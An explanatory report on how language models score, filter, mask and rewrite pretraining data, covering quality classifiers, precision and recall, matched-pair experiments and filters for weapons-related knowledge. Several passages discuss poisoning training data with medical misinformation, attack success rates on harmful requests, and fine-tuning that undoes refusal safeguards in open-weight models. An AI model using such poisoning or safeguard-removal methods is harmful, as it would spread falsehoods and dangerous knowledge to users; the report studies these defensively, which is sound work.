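# Using language models to filter and rewrite training data for safety and accuracy

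## What training data is and what a language model can do to it

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it learns nearly all of its abilities from the text its developers train it on. Developers have always cleaned that text first, and in the last few years many have used other language models to do part of the cleaning by scoring documents, removing some, rewriting others and writing new captions for images. They hope the model they train will learn less dangerous information, behave better and get more facts right. To test whether the editing helps, researchers train one model on the edited data and another on the unrevised data, which is the same dataset before any language model has changed it.

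### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the training text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and the model learns to predict the next token. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) puts the pretraining data of recent open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is too much for any human staff to read.

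Few developers publish what they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 76% of their 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Academic PDFs made up 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks 0.04%.

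Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, is a later and much shorter stage of training on selected data. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. A little over half of that text was synthetic, meaning other models wrote it. The rest was mostly code and the better web pages from the earlier stage.

Fine-tuning comes last and uses the least data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers. These answers often come from a teacher model, which is a model whose outputs are used to train another. Ettinger and colleagues then also trained their model on pairs of better and worse answers and had it practice on tasks such as mathematics problems with checkable solutions.

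### What is wrong with raw web text

Much of a web page is menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a small language model to clean pages. On a test sample, stripping out this boilerplate alone removed 58% of the tokens. Some pages contain nothing else; one in their sample was a database error message. Web data also contains many duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules on length, symbols, repetition and language cut these by 85%, to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

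Abuse is rarer, but at this scale a few percent is still a great deal of text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it, as a history of riots does. The language model GPT-4o labelled pages from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned datasets drawn from it. It classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of the text as toxic and between 3.4% and 10.6% as topical. These figures are rough, because the same method missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a set of 491 pages labelled by experts.

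Dangerous technical detail is harder to identify because it uses the same vocabulary as ordinary science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched for terms connected with biological threats and found at least two in 8.4% of their pretraining documents. The share was 9.4% in their mid-training data, where a more careful check cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

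Training data also contains personal information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images paired with text, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show someone's résumé.

Training data also contains falsehoods, which no word list can catch. Even small amounts may matter. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data.

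### One page, edited six ways

A page of training data might come from a household-tips forum, with a menu and a cookie notice around the posts. One user explains how to remove limescale from a kettle with diluted vinegar, but wrongly adds that water boils at 90 °C at sea level. Another user calls the first user an idiot, names two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, recommends using the mixture on a noisy neighbour, and posts the neighbour's phone number.

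A language model can score a text without changing it. The model receives the text with written instructions and returns a number, such as 1 out of 5 for educational value or 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a harm scale from 0 to 5 and asked for a brief reason with each score, which they report improved the scores. For very large datasets, developers usually use a distilled classifier instead, which is a small model trained to copy the large one's labels.

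To delete pages, a filter needs a threshold score at which it removes them. If the forum page reaches that score, the filter deletes the kettle advice along with the gas recipe. Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are of the targeted kind, and recall is the share of all pages of that kind that the filter flags. A stricter threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision.

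Masking keeps the page in the dataset but hides part of it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The first, loss masking, leaves the gas recipe in the input, so the model can use it to predict the words that follow. Training leaves the model's errors on the recipe itself out of the loss, the measure of error that determines how the parameters change. The second version replaces each token of the recipe with a blank placeholder. This prevents the model from learning about the recipe, which remains a risk with loss masking, but it leaves a gap in text that loss masking would keep coherent. A cruder alternative, which Yu and colleagues call editing, is to delete the offending lines.

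Tagging keeps all the training data and adds a warning to the unsafe parts. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and never put it in safe text. When the trained model generates text, software can check how likely the marker is to come next in each candidate continuation and drop the half where it is most likely.

Rephrasing restates the page in another style or format and keeps its content. The forum thread might become a short encyclopaedia entry on limescale. A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with its source, even where the source is wrong, so a faithful entry would still say that water boils at 90 °C. Yu and colleagues rephrase pages that are too messy to keep but have some educational content. In one of their examples, a cluttered listing for a second-hand book on British composers becomes readable text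 with every detail preserved.

Recontextualisation is for harmful text. If a page described mixing two products to make a toxic gas for revenge, the rewritten page would warn readers never to mix them, explain what the gas does to the lungs, and treat the revenge plan as a crime. Maini and colleagues turned a page that had a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and was half comment-form boilerplate, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.

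Images can also be re-captioned, which means replacing the existing caption with a model's description. Hong and colleagues explain that the caption in web-scraped collections is usually the alt-text, a description that the site's owner attached for people who cannot see the picture. If the forum page has a photograph of the kettle with the alt-text "IMG_3785 best price free delivery", a model might replace that with "a steel kettle with white scale around the spout". Re-captioning adds a false statement to the dataset if the model also wrongly says that the kettle is Italian.

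### What "safety" and "accuracy" mean

Safety and accuracy can each mean two things. Safety can mean that the model has less dangerous knowledge, so that it could not explain how to make a toxic gas even if it did not refuse. It can also mean less harmful behaviour, which researchers often measure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model complies with. Accuracy can refer to whether the statements in the training data are true or to how well the trained model scores on standard tests.

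A method that helps with one of these can harm another. The recontextualised forum page should make a model less inclined to recommend poisoning the neighbours, but it still teaches which two products to mix. Deleting harmful text can remove that kind of knowledge but make a model easier to attack. When Maini and colleagues trained only on text with a harm score of 0, the attack success rate, measured after harmless fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They argue that a model with no exposure to unsafe text never learns how to respond to it. That may be right, though such a selective subset probably also differs from the full dataset in subject matter. Rathi and Radford found the reverse for specialist knowledge. Models trained on data with medical text filtered out responded better to refusal training on medical questions than unfiltered models did.

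High test scores also do not show that the data was true. In the poisoning experiment by Alber and colleagues, performance on standard language tests did not change.

### The matched-pair experiment

The basic test of an editing method is to train two models that differ only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained models that all had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, each on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through it to reach the same total. Otherwise, a filtered model might have been weaker only because it had trained on fewer tokens.

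Keeping the token count fixed has a side effect when filters are heavier. Yu and colleagues cleaned 18 million web pages in several ways and trained models of three sizes on each cleaned version. Each score below is an average over 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect result.

| Training data | Distinct tokens | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text, no cleaning | 17.7 billion | 0.133 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
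| C4 rules | 5.1 billion | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.241 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 billion | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 billion | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.279 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 0.153 | 0.273 | 0.318 |

The C4 rules help the smallest model slightly and hurt the largest one a good deal. The largest model trains on 55.9 billion tokens, so it goes through the C4-filtered text about eleven times. Some of the damage may come from that repetition, which a developer with more web pages to filter could reduce.

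Chance also affects the scores. Yu and colleagues trained the 400M model on the ReScraper data five times with different random starting points, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.004. ReScraper's lead over the FineWeb rules at that size is 0.007, based on a single run of each, so it is weak evidence that ReScraper is better. Its leads over all three rule sets are wider at the larger sizes.

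These experiments are small because training large models is expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Training a matched pair at that size would cost twice as much and answer one question about one filter. By contrast, Yu and colleagues trained their 400-million-parameter model in 26 processor-hours and their 2.8-billion-parameter model in 740. Many published comparisons use models in that size range, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues are at the large end.

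Small models are poorly suited to some questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes their test scores as noisy or no better than guessing. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, could not train models big enough to show truly dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. Dataset rankings from small models do carry over to larger ones to some extent. In *DataDecide* (2025), which compared 25 datasets, the better of two datasets for a model of 150 million parameters was also better about 80% of the time for a model of one billion, which is still small.

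Even identical training settings can make a comparison between datasets unfair, because each dataset has its own best settings and the chosen ones may suit one dataset better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, the second with duplicates removed more strictly. Slightly raising the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, reversed which version gave the better model. They propose training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models of a billion parameters.

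### From word lists to language models

The oldest filters are lists of banned words and web addresses, together with rules about length and punctuation. They take little compute but are imprecise. Mendu and colleagues point out that a blocklist can remove an article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm", and audits of such lists have found that they remove other harmless text too. Yu and colleagues had a large language model review 5,000 pages, and it judged that 31% to 65% of the pages each common rule drops were worth keeping. These figures measure disagreement between the rules and the model, which can also be wrong. Researchers later trained small classifiers on examples of good and bad text, and by 2024 they were using language models to rate and rephrase pages. Models that write line-by-line edits came soon after.

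The newer tools are mostly used in addition to the older ones. Ettinger and colleagues still start their web pipeline with a list of blocked addresses, then apply rules, then small classifiers for topic and quality. They did use a language model to look for personal data in academic PDFs, where it had to distinguish a bank statement from a conference paper that names its authors. One reason to use language models sparingly is the computing time they require. ReScraper has only 0.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, yet cleaning its 18 million pages took 494 processor-hours, about twice what it took to train the 1.4B model on the cleaned pages.

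## How a language model scores and filters a web-scale dataset

A large language model can rate a web page against written instructions, but running one over the whole web would be too expensive. Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month. *Pulpie* (Minhas and Nigam, 2026) gives prices for two small models that strip menus and advertisements out of pages. Cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with the paper's own 210-million-parameter model and $159,000 with a competing 600-million-parameter model. At those rates, cleaning all of Common Crawl would cost about $2.4 million or $48 million, and models that can follow detailed instructions about a page's content are usually far bigger than either.

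Developers therefore do most of the scoring with a distilled classifier. They write a rubric, have the large model score a sample, train the classifier on those scores, run it over the full dataset, and pick a score threshold for keeping documents. Then they train a model on the remaining data to check whether the filtering helped.

### The rubric and the labels

The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They built FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text, then looked for its most educational pages. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.

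The model scores each page by adding up points. A page gets one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even with advertising mixed in. It gets another if it covers such a topic, even if superficially or in a disorganised way, and a third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from a school curriculum. The last two points are for pages well suited to teaching children. The model writes a short justification before it gives the total. Penedo and colleagues aimed the rubric at school-level knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

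None of these points depends on whether the page is accurate. The forum thread about limescale would probably get one or two points, and its claim that water boils at 90 °C would not lower its score.

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), also from 2024, is a testbed for comparing filters. It gives research groups the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes and 53 tests. The filter behind its main dataset was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. The good examples came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. The filter uses no rubric and scores a page highly if its wording resembles that of the good examples. Language models still influence the result, because GPT-4 wrote most of OpenHermes.

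### The cheap copy

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is a small embedding model, a neural network that turns a page into a list of numbers, with an extra layer that converts the list into a score. Running it over all 15 trillion tokens took about 6,000 processor-hours. DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a much simpler program that learns a weight for each word and short run of words, then combines the weights into a score. It captures almost no information about word order, but it is fast enough to run without specialised processors.

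DCLM compared several filters using models of about a billion parameters, and fastText, the simpler program, surprisingly beat a method that prompts a language model about each page. A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the resulting data scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The classifier's training examples seem to matter more than its sophistication, since fastText did noticeably worse with Wikipedia pages as the good examples.

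### Precision, recall and rare text

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Writing TP for true positives, the harmful documents it rightly flags, and FP and FN for the two mistakes, the standard measures are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

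F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low whenever either of them is low.

When the targeted text is rare, a filter with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still have poor precision. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, and that a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents. It catches 4,750 harmful documents and misses 250. It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless documents, so only 19% of the 24,650 documents it deletes are harmful. Its F1 is 0.32. Accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, is misleading here because this filter scores 98%, while a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.5%.

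The same filter's precision would be about 2% if only 500 of the million documents were harmful, and about 98% if half of them were. Published precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without the share of harmful text in the test set, and researchers often test on sets where that share is much higher than on the web.

They do so because recall is hard to measure on ordinary text. In the example, the filter passed 975,350 documents, including the 250 it missed. A researcher who read 10,000 of the passed documents at random would expect to find two or three of the missed ones.

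Losing even 2% of the harmless text can be a problem because the losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. A filter for dangerous biology will make most of its mistakes on other biology, so the training data could lose a good deal of text about virology and almost none about cooking. Filters can also remove some social groups' writing more often than others'.

### Adding a second stage

A cascade improves precision by sending the documents one classifier flags to a second, usually slower and better, classifier and deleting only those that both flag. In the example, the slower classifier processes 24,650 documents instead of a million. If its recall is also 95%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it flags about 4,513 of the 4,750 harmful documents it receives and 995 of the 19,900 harmless ones. Precision rises to 82%, but overall recall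 falls to 90% because each stage misses some harmful text.

It is optimistic to assume the errors are independent, because both classifiers may have learned from the same large model's labels or may react to the same vocabulary. If one wrongly flags a lecture on anthrax, the other often will too. If the slower classifier repeats half of the false alarms, 9,950 harmless documents stay on the list and precision is 31%. If it repeats them all, precision is about 18%, slightly worse than with no second stage. Correlated misses do less damage, because when both classifiers overlook the same harmful documents, the slower one wrongly clears fewer of those the first one caught.

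A developer who cares more about recall can delete a document when either classifier flags it. If the classifiers' errors are independent, this leaves only about 13 of the 5,000 harmful documents in the data, but it deletes almost 69,000 harmless ones. Filters for weapons knowledge have mostly deleted a document only when it is flagged twice, first by a search for suspicious terms that takes little compute and then by a classifier.

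### Where to put the threshold

Moving the score threshold by one point can change the amount of text kept severalfold. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), requiring a score of at least 3 on the FineWeb-Edu scale keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and requiring at least 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

Whether the smaller or larger set is better depends on how long the model will train. A run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the smaller set more than eleven times but the larger one fewer than three, and repetition helps much less after about four passes. NVIDIA considers both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM unsuitable for runs of that length because each discards up to 90% of its text.

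NVIDIA built *Nemotron-CC* (2025) to provide both quality and quantity. It combines several classifiers, relies less on fixed rules and adds rephrased text. In a short run of 1 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best part of the data scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. A model trained on data from the full 6.3-trillion-token dataset only matched the DCLM model on that test, but the full dataset has four times as many distinct tokens of original web text as DCLM. A strict quality threshold therefore suits a short run, while a developer planning a long one should probably accept lower-quality pages.

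For safety, how much harm each kind of mistake does matters more than the number of passes. A developer filtering for quality can tolerate some bad pages, but one trying to keep a recipe for poison gas out of a model may want a threshold low enough to delete many harmless chemistry pages too.

### Training a model to see if it worked

Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, treats text as "lower quality" if it lowers the performance of a model trained on it. Under this definition, quality has to be measured by training models, not by reading the text. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to choose between versions of the data. This took about 80,000 processor-hours, more than ten times as many as scoring the whole dataset for educational value. Most of these models had 1.71 billion parameters and were trained on 28 billion tokens. For each version of the data, they trained two models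 on different random samples and averaged the scores.

Contrary to its initial assumption, FineWeb found that removing duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot separately worked better than removing them across all 96 snapshots at once. Removing them across all snapshots, working backwards from the newest, produced a model hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In a snapshot from 2013, this procedure removed about 90% of the text. A model trained on the 31 billion tokens that survived was worse than one trained on 171 billion tokens recovered from the discarded text. The surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because such pages are less often copied from year to year. Removing duplicates within each snapshot also left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

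Filtering for educational value raised the MMLU score from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, using the same number of training tokens. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. A rubric about schoolteaching should help most on tests like these, so we can't infer much from them about whether the model got better at other tasks, such as following a conversation on a forum.

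Filters can also raise benchmark scores by keeping test answers in the training data. Nathan Godey and colleagues, in a paper featured on Common Crawl's website, found that neural quality filters amplify contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A page of exam questions with answers is educational by almost any rubric, so these filters tend to keep it.

Better data accounts for much of the recent progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The factor of 12.0 includes the effect of broader crawls as well as better filtering, and they measured it with fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

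### Generative Curation

All the filters described so far work on text that another program has already extracted from a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. These extraction programs follow fixed rules and make different mistakes, for instance with tables or computer code. The filter can only keep or reject the extracted text, so changing its threshold can't restore a useful table that extraction has mangled.

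*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) uses one language model for both jobs. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. On the household-tips forum, such a model could remove the menu and cookie notice and keep the thread, whereas a conventional filter might have rejected the page for its clutter.

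Liang applied this method and two existing pipelines to the same pool of Common Crawl data. The method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline and 1.3 times as many as the Nemotron-CC pipeline. To compare the quality of the three datasets, Liang also trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on them and measured the models' bits per byte.

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts a text that it has not seen. At each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and this costs it −log₂ *p* bits. A token that the model thought had a one-in-four chance costs 2 bits, and one that it was certain of costs nothing. The measure is the total cost divided by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters (one byte for an ordinary English letter):

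bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | preceding tokens)

A lower score is better. Researchers divide by the number of bytes because it is the same for every model. Models split text into tokens differently, so dividing by the number of tokens would make a model with long tokens look worse than it is. Models also have to be compared on the same text, because some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), one DeepSeek model scores 0.202 on private computer code and 0.404 on research papers.

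Models trained on Liang's data had lower bits per byte than those trained on either of the other datasets, at all three sizes and on both sets of evaluations. The largest reduction was 12.9%, which would lower the number of bits needed for a 1,000-byte passage from 800 to about 697.

Running a large model on every page would still take too much computing power, so Liang distilled it into a cascade of three small ones: fastText; a transformer (the usual neural network design for language models) with 26 million parameters; and a version of BERT (an older text-reading network) with 68 million. Together they are less than half the size of Minhas and Nigam's model. The cascade matches the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page.

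That figure needs the same caution as accuracy did in the earlier example. If the large model discarded 90% of pages, a program that discarded everything would agree with it 90% of the time. The training results are better evidence. The cascade cut the best bits per byte that Liang observed by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. It probably beat the large model it imitates because it uses little enough compute to process many more pages, which gives the larger models being trained more fresh text.

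Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. It is thirteen times the size of FineWeb-Edu and large enough by itself to pretrain some recent open-weight models in a single pass. The specification defines useful data, and the gains are in predicting text, measured in bits per byte. A developer could add safety instructions to the specification, but these results don't show how well a model would follow them.

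### Sorting documents instead of deleting them

A threshold treats a page that barely passes the same as an excellent one. Datakit, the pipeline of the open-source Marin project, avoids this by deciding how often to use each kind of document. According to Held, Datakit's most recent large run, in September 2026, began with 18.71 billion documents from 152 open datasets. Datakit removed 2.33 billion duplicates and every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's answers, which partly protects against the contamination that Godey and colleagues found.

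It then assigned each remaining document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, making 200 groups. The boundaries between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so code is not penalized for differing from prose. The Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the groups. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and used it to choose each group's weight in the large run.

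A threshold is a special case of this weighting, with a weight of zero for every group below the line and equal weights above it. Learned weights allow the best documents to appear many times and poor ones occasionally. Held argues that the poor ones are worth including because much of the text a model later processes is messy. However, about 1,000 runs is not many for estimating 200 weights, and the formula is based on small models, whose rankings of datasets only partly carry over to larger ones. The approach is less suitable for dangerous text, since a model can still learn something from a document that appears rarely.

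Other current pipelines mix the two approaches. *InfiX-V1* (2026) sorts web pages by subject and purpose and drops the categories that consist mostly of poor pages. It then uses classifiers to remove individual pages from the remaining categories. It also labels documents by educational level so that science and mathematics can appear more often.

### Filtering data that is already filtered

A filter that works well on raw web text may be useless on a cleaner dataset. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested several selection methods on ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset that NVIDIA had already filtered and rebalanced. Each method picked the same number of documents, about 2.6% of the total. The results below are three-run averages for the paper's largest models, which have 1.3 billion parameters. The test score covers 22 tasks.

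| Selection method | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Test score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
| DCLM-style classifier | 0.7499 | 0.247 |
| Pages of medium difficulty for a small model | 0.7267 | 0.254 |
| Topic weights learned from small runs | 0.7124 | 0.257 |
| AutoData, tuned for bits per byte | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| AutoData, tuned for test score | 0.7064 | 0.273 |

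The DCLM-style classifier did worse on both measures than picking documents at random. The bits-per-byte comparison is slightly unfair to it, because the evaluation text came from ClimbMix itself, and a random sample resembles that text more closely than any filtered one. But this does not explain the classifier's lower test score.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. It distinguishes filtering that improves a model's final result from filtering that only reaches the same result with less data. It shows that if the training data already matches what the developer wants the model to predict, no way of selecting from it can improve the final result. FineWeb-Edu is the opposite case, because ordinary web text looks very little like a school exam. To check whether filtering could improve the final result before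 paying for expensive filtering, the paper proposes comparing an unfiltered model's error on its training data with its error on the target text.

AutoData uses language models to write programs that select pages, rather than to score the pages themselves. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro proposed 1,200 programs in total. After each proposal, software trained small models on the chosen documents and reported the result to the language model, which then revised its program. One of the two winning programs picks a third of its data at random, and the other picks half. They select the rest by combining measures such as length, repetition and predictability, and they add random noise so that the highest-scoring documents are not always chosen. The best program beats random selection by 0.012 on the test score, which is about the same as the variation between its own runs, so its advantage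 at this size is uncertain. The finding that ordinary filters perform poorly is better supported.

### How far to trust a model's score

A distilled classifier reproduces its teacher's mistakes and adds its own. On held-out pages, the FineWeb-Edu classifier had an F1 of 82% at the threshold of 3. That score was computed against Llama's labels, so it measures agreement with Llama and would be just as high if those labels were wrong in some consistent way. The two sources of error can add up. When Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it missed roughly a fifth of toxic pages. A classifier that caught 95% of the toxic pages such a judge catches, and no others, would find only about 76% of all toxic pages.

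Agreement with human raters may be the wrong target for a quality filter. DCLM asked graduate students and professors in AI to rate about 500 documents, and the filters that agreed best with these ratings did not produce the best models. People may prefer polished writing and undervalue the variety that a model needs. For harmfulness, however, expert labels are the best standard available, because whether a page promotes self-harm or discusses its prevention depends on what the page means to human readers.

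Scores also depend on the prompt and the model that judges. Asking for brief reasons helped Maini and colleagues, and Penedo and colleagues found a point-by-point scale more reliable than the others they tried. Hugging Face tested two Mixtral models, Llama 3, and a jury that pooled the scores of all three. Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results.

Factual accuracy is harder to score than quality or harm because the judge has to know the right answer. Meng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash count the false claims and invalid reasoning steps in some of their documents, and made the counts available to the models that wrote selection programs. Neither winning program uses the counts, but this is weak evidence that they are unhelpful, because a program that relied on them could not have ranked the documents that lacked them.

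Examples are easier to judge when they can be checked against something other than a model's opinion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training pipeline that compares candidate examples with published answers or derivations, runs code, consults model judges and checks whether repeated attempts at a problem agree. The pipeline sends failing examples back for repair a limited number of times before dropping them. This works for mathematics and programming, but most web pages have no reference answer, so a filter checking the claim about water boiling at 90 °C can rely only on the judge's own knowledge.

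## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A filter for dangerous knowledge only has to recognise a page's subject. It doesn't have to judge whether the page is true, and a correct page about making a weapon is worse than a mistaken one. Developers can also deal with such knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse requests for it or by trying unlearning, a group of methods meant to erase a subject from a finished model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo these safeguards (each step adjusts the parameters once, after one batch of text). This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

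Four studies published between August 2025 and October 2026 tested whether filtering the pretraining data works better. Each trained models from scratch with and without the targeted material, and none tested the models for real weapons recipes. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP. Rathi and Radford removed medical material from the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead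 of text.

### Recognising the documents

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they used language models to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions.

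The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Lower-scoring methods included fastText and a comparison of how well two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, predict a document. The team also compiled a list of dangerous names, but did not give it an F1 because it covers only some kinds of harm.

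Running Sonnet over the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the team used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter did worse than the small model alone, even though Sonnet had the highest score. Models trained on the two-step filter's output even scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Sonnet wrote, and that labelled examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt does. The cause may also be simpler. If the filter deletes only documents that both classifiers flag, the second classifier can only restore documents the first would have deleted. That would explain why the filter was weaker, but not why the filtered model scored above the unfiltered one, which may be chance. Either way, an F1 score measured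 on synthetic documents is a poor guide to how well a filter will work. Adding the list of names did not consistently help either, so the final filter used only the small model.

O'Brien and colleagues built a list of terms to flag documents containing dangerous biology knowledge. They started with 24,453 biology papers collected for the WMDP test as examples of the knowledge it covers. The language model Llama 3.3 70B processed 15,231 of these papers, listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. After the team dropped terms that were too common in general biology, 6,178 remained. On a test set that included web pages, the list flagged 98% of the targeted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targeted ones.

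The simpler version of the filter deletes any document with two or more listed terms. The other version sends these documents to ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT that can process longer texts. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples for this classifier were scientific papers, so it might have learned to recognise only the style of a journal. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents labelled by the larger Llama.

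ModernBERT used a very low threshold, removing any document to which it gave more than about a 1% probability of containing the targeted material. Even so, adding the classifier cut the share of mid-training documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. With a 50% threshold, the two-stage filter would have removed only 2.0% of mid-training documents and 0.9% of pretraining documents, so most of the deleted text was probably harmless even by the classifier's estimate. The full two-stage filter, including producing the labels, added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model.

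### How much the models still knew

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, filling the gaps in the filtered dataset from a larger pool. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a 33% reduction because blind guessing already gives 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

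Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, since random guessing would still get a quarter of the questions right. But the absolute change is about three questions in a hundred, and the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. If a model has either learned an answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of 33.7% means that it has learned about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. Chen and colleagues also tried several thresholds and reported this one in detail, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is. They describe the models only as medium-sized, so it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a flagship model.

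O'Brien and colleagues found larger effects with a more careful test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. The team left those 405 out of its main multiple-choice test. It also built a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and takes the most probable one as the model's choice.

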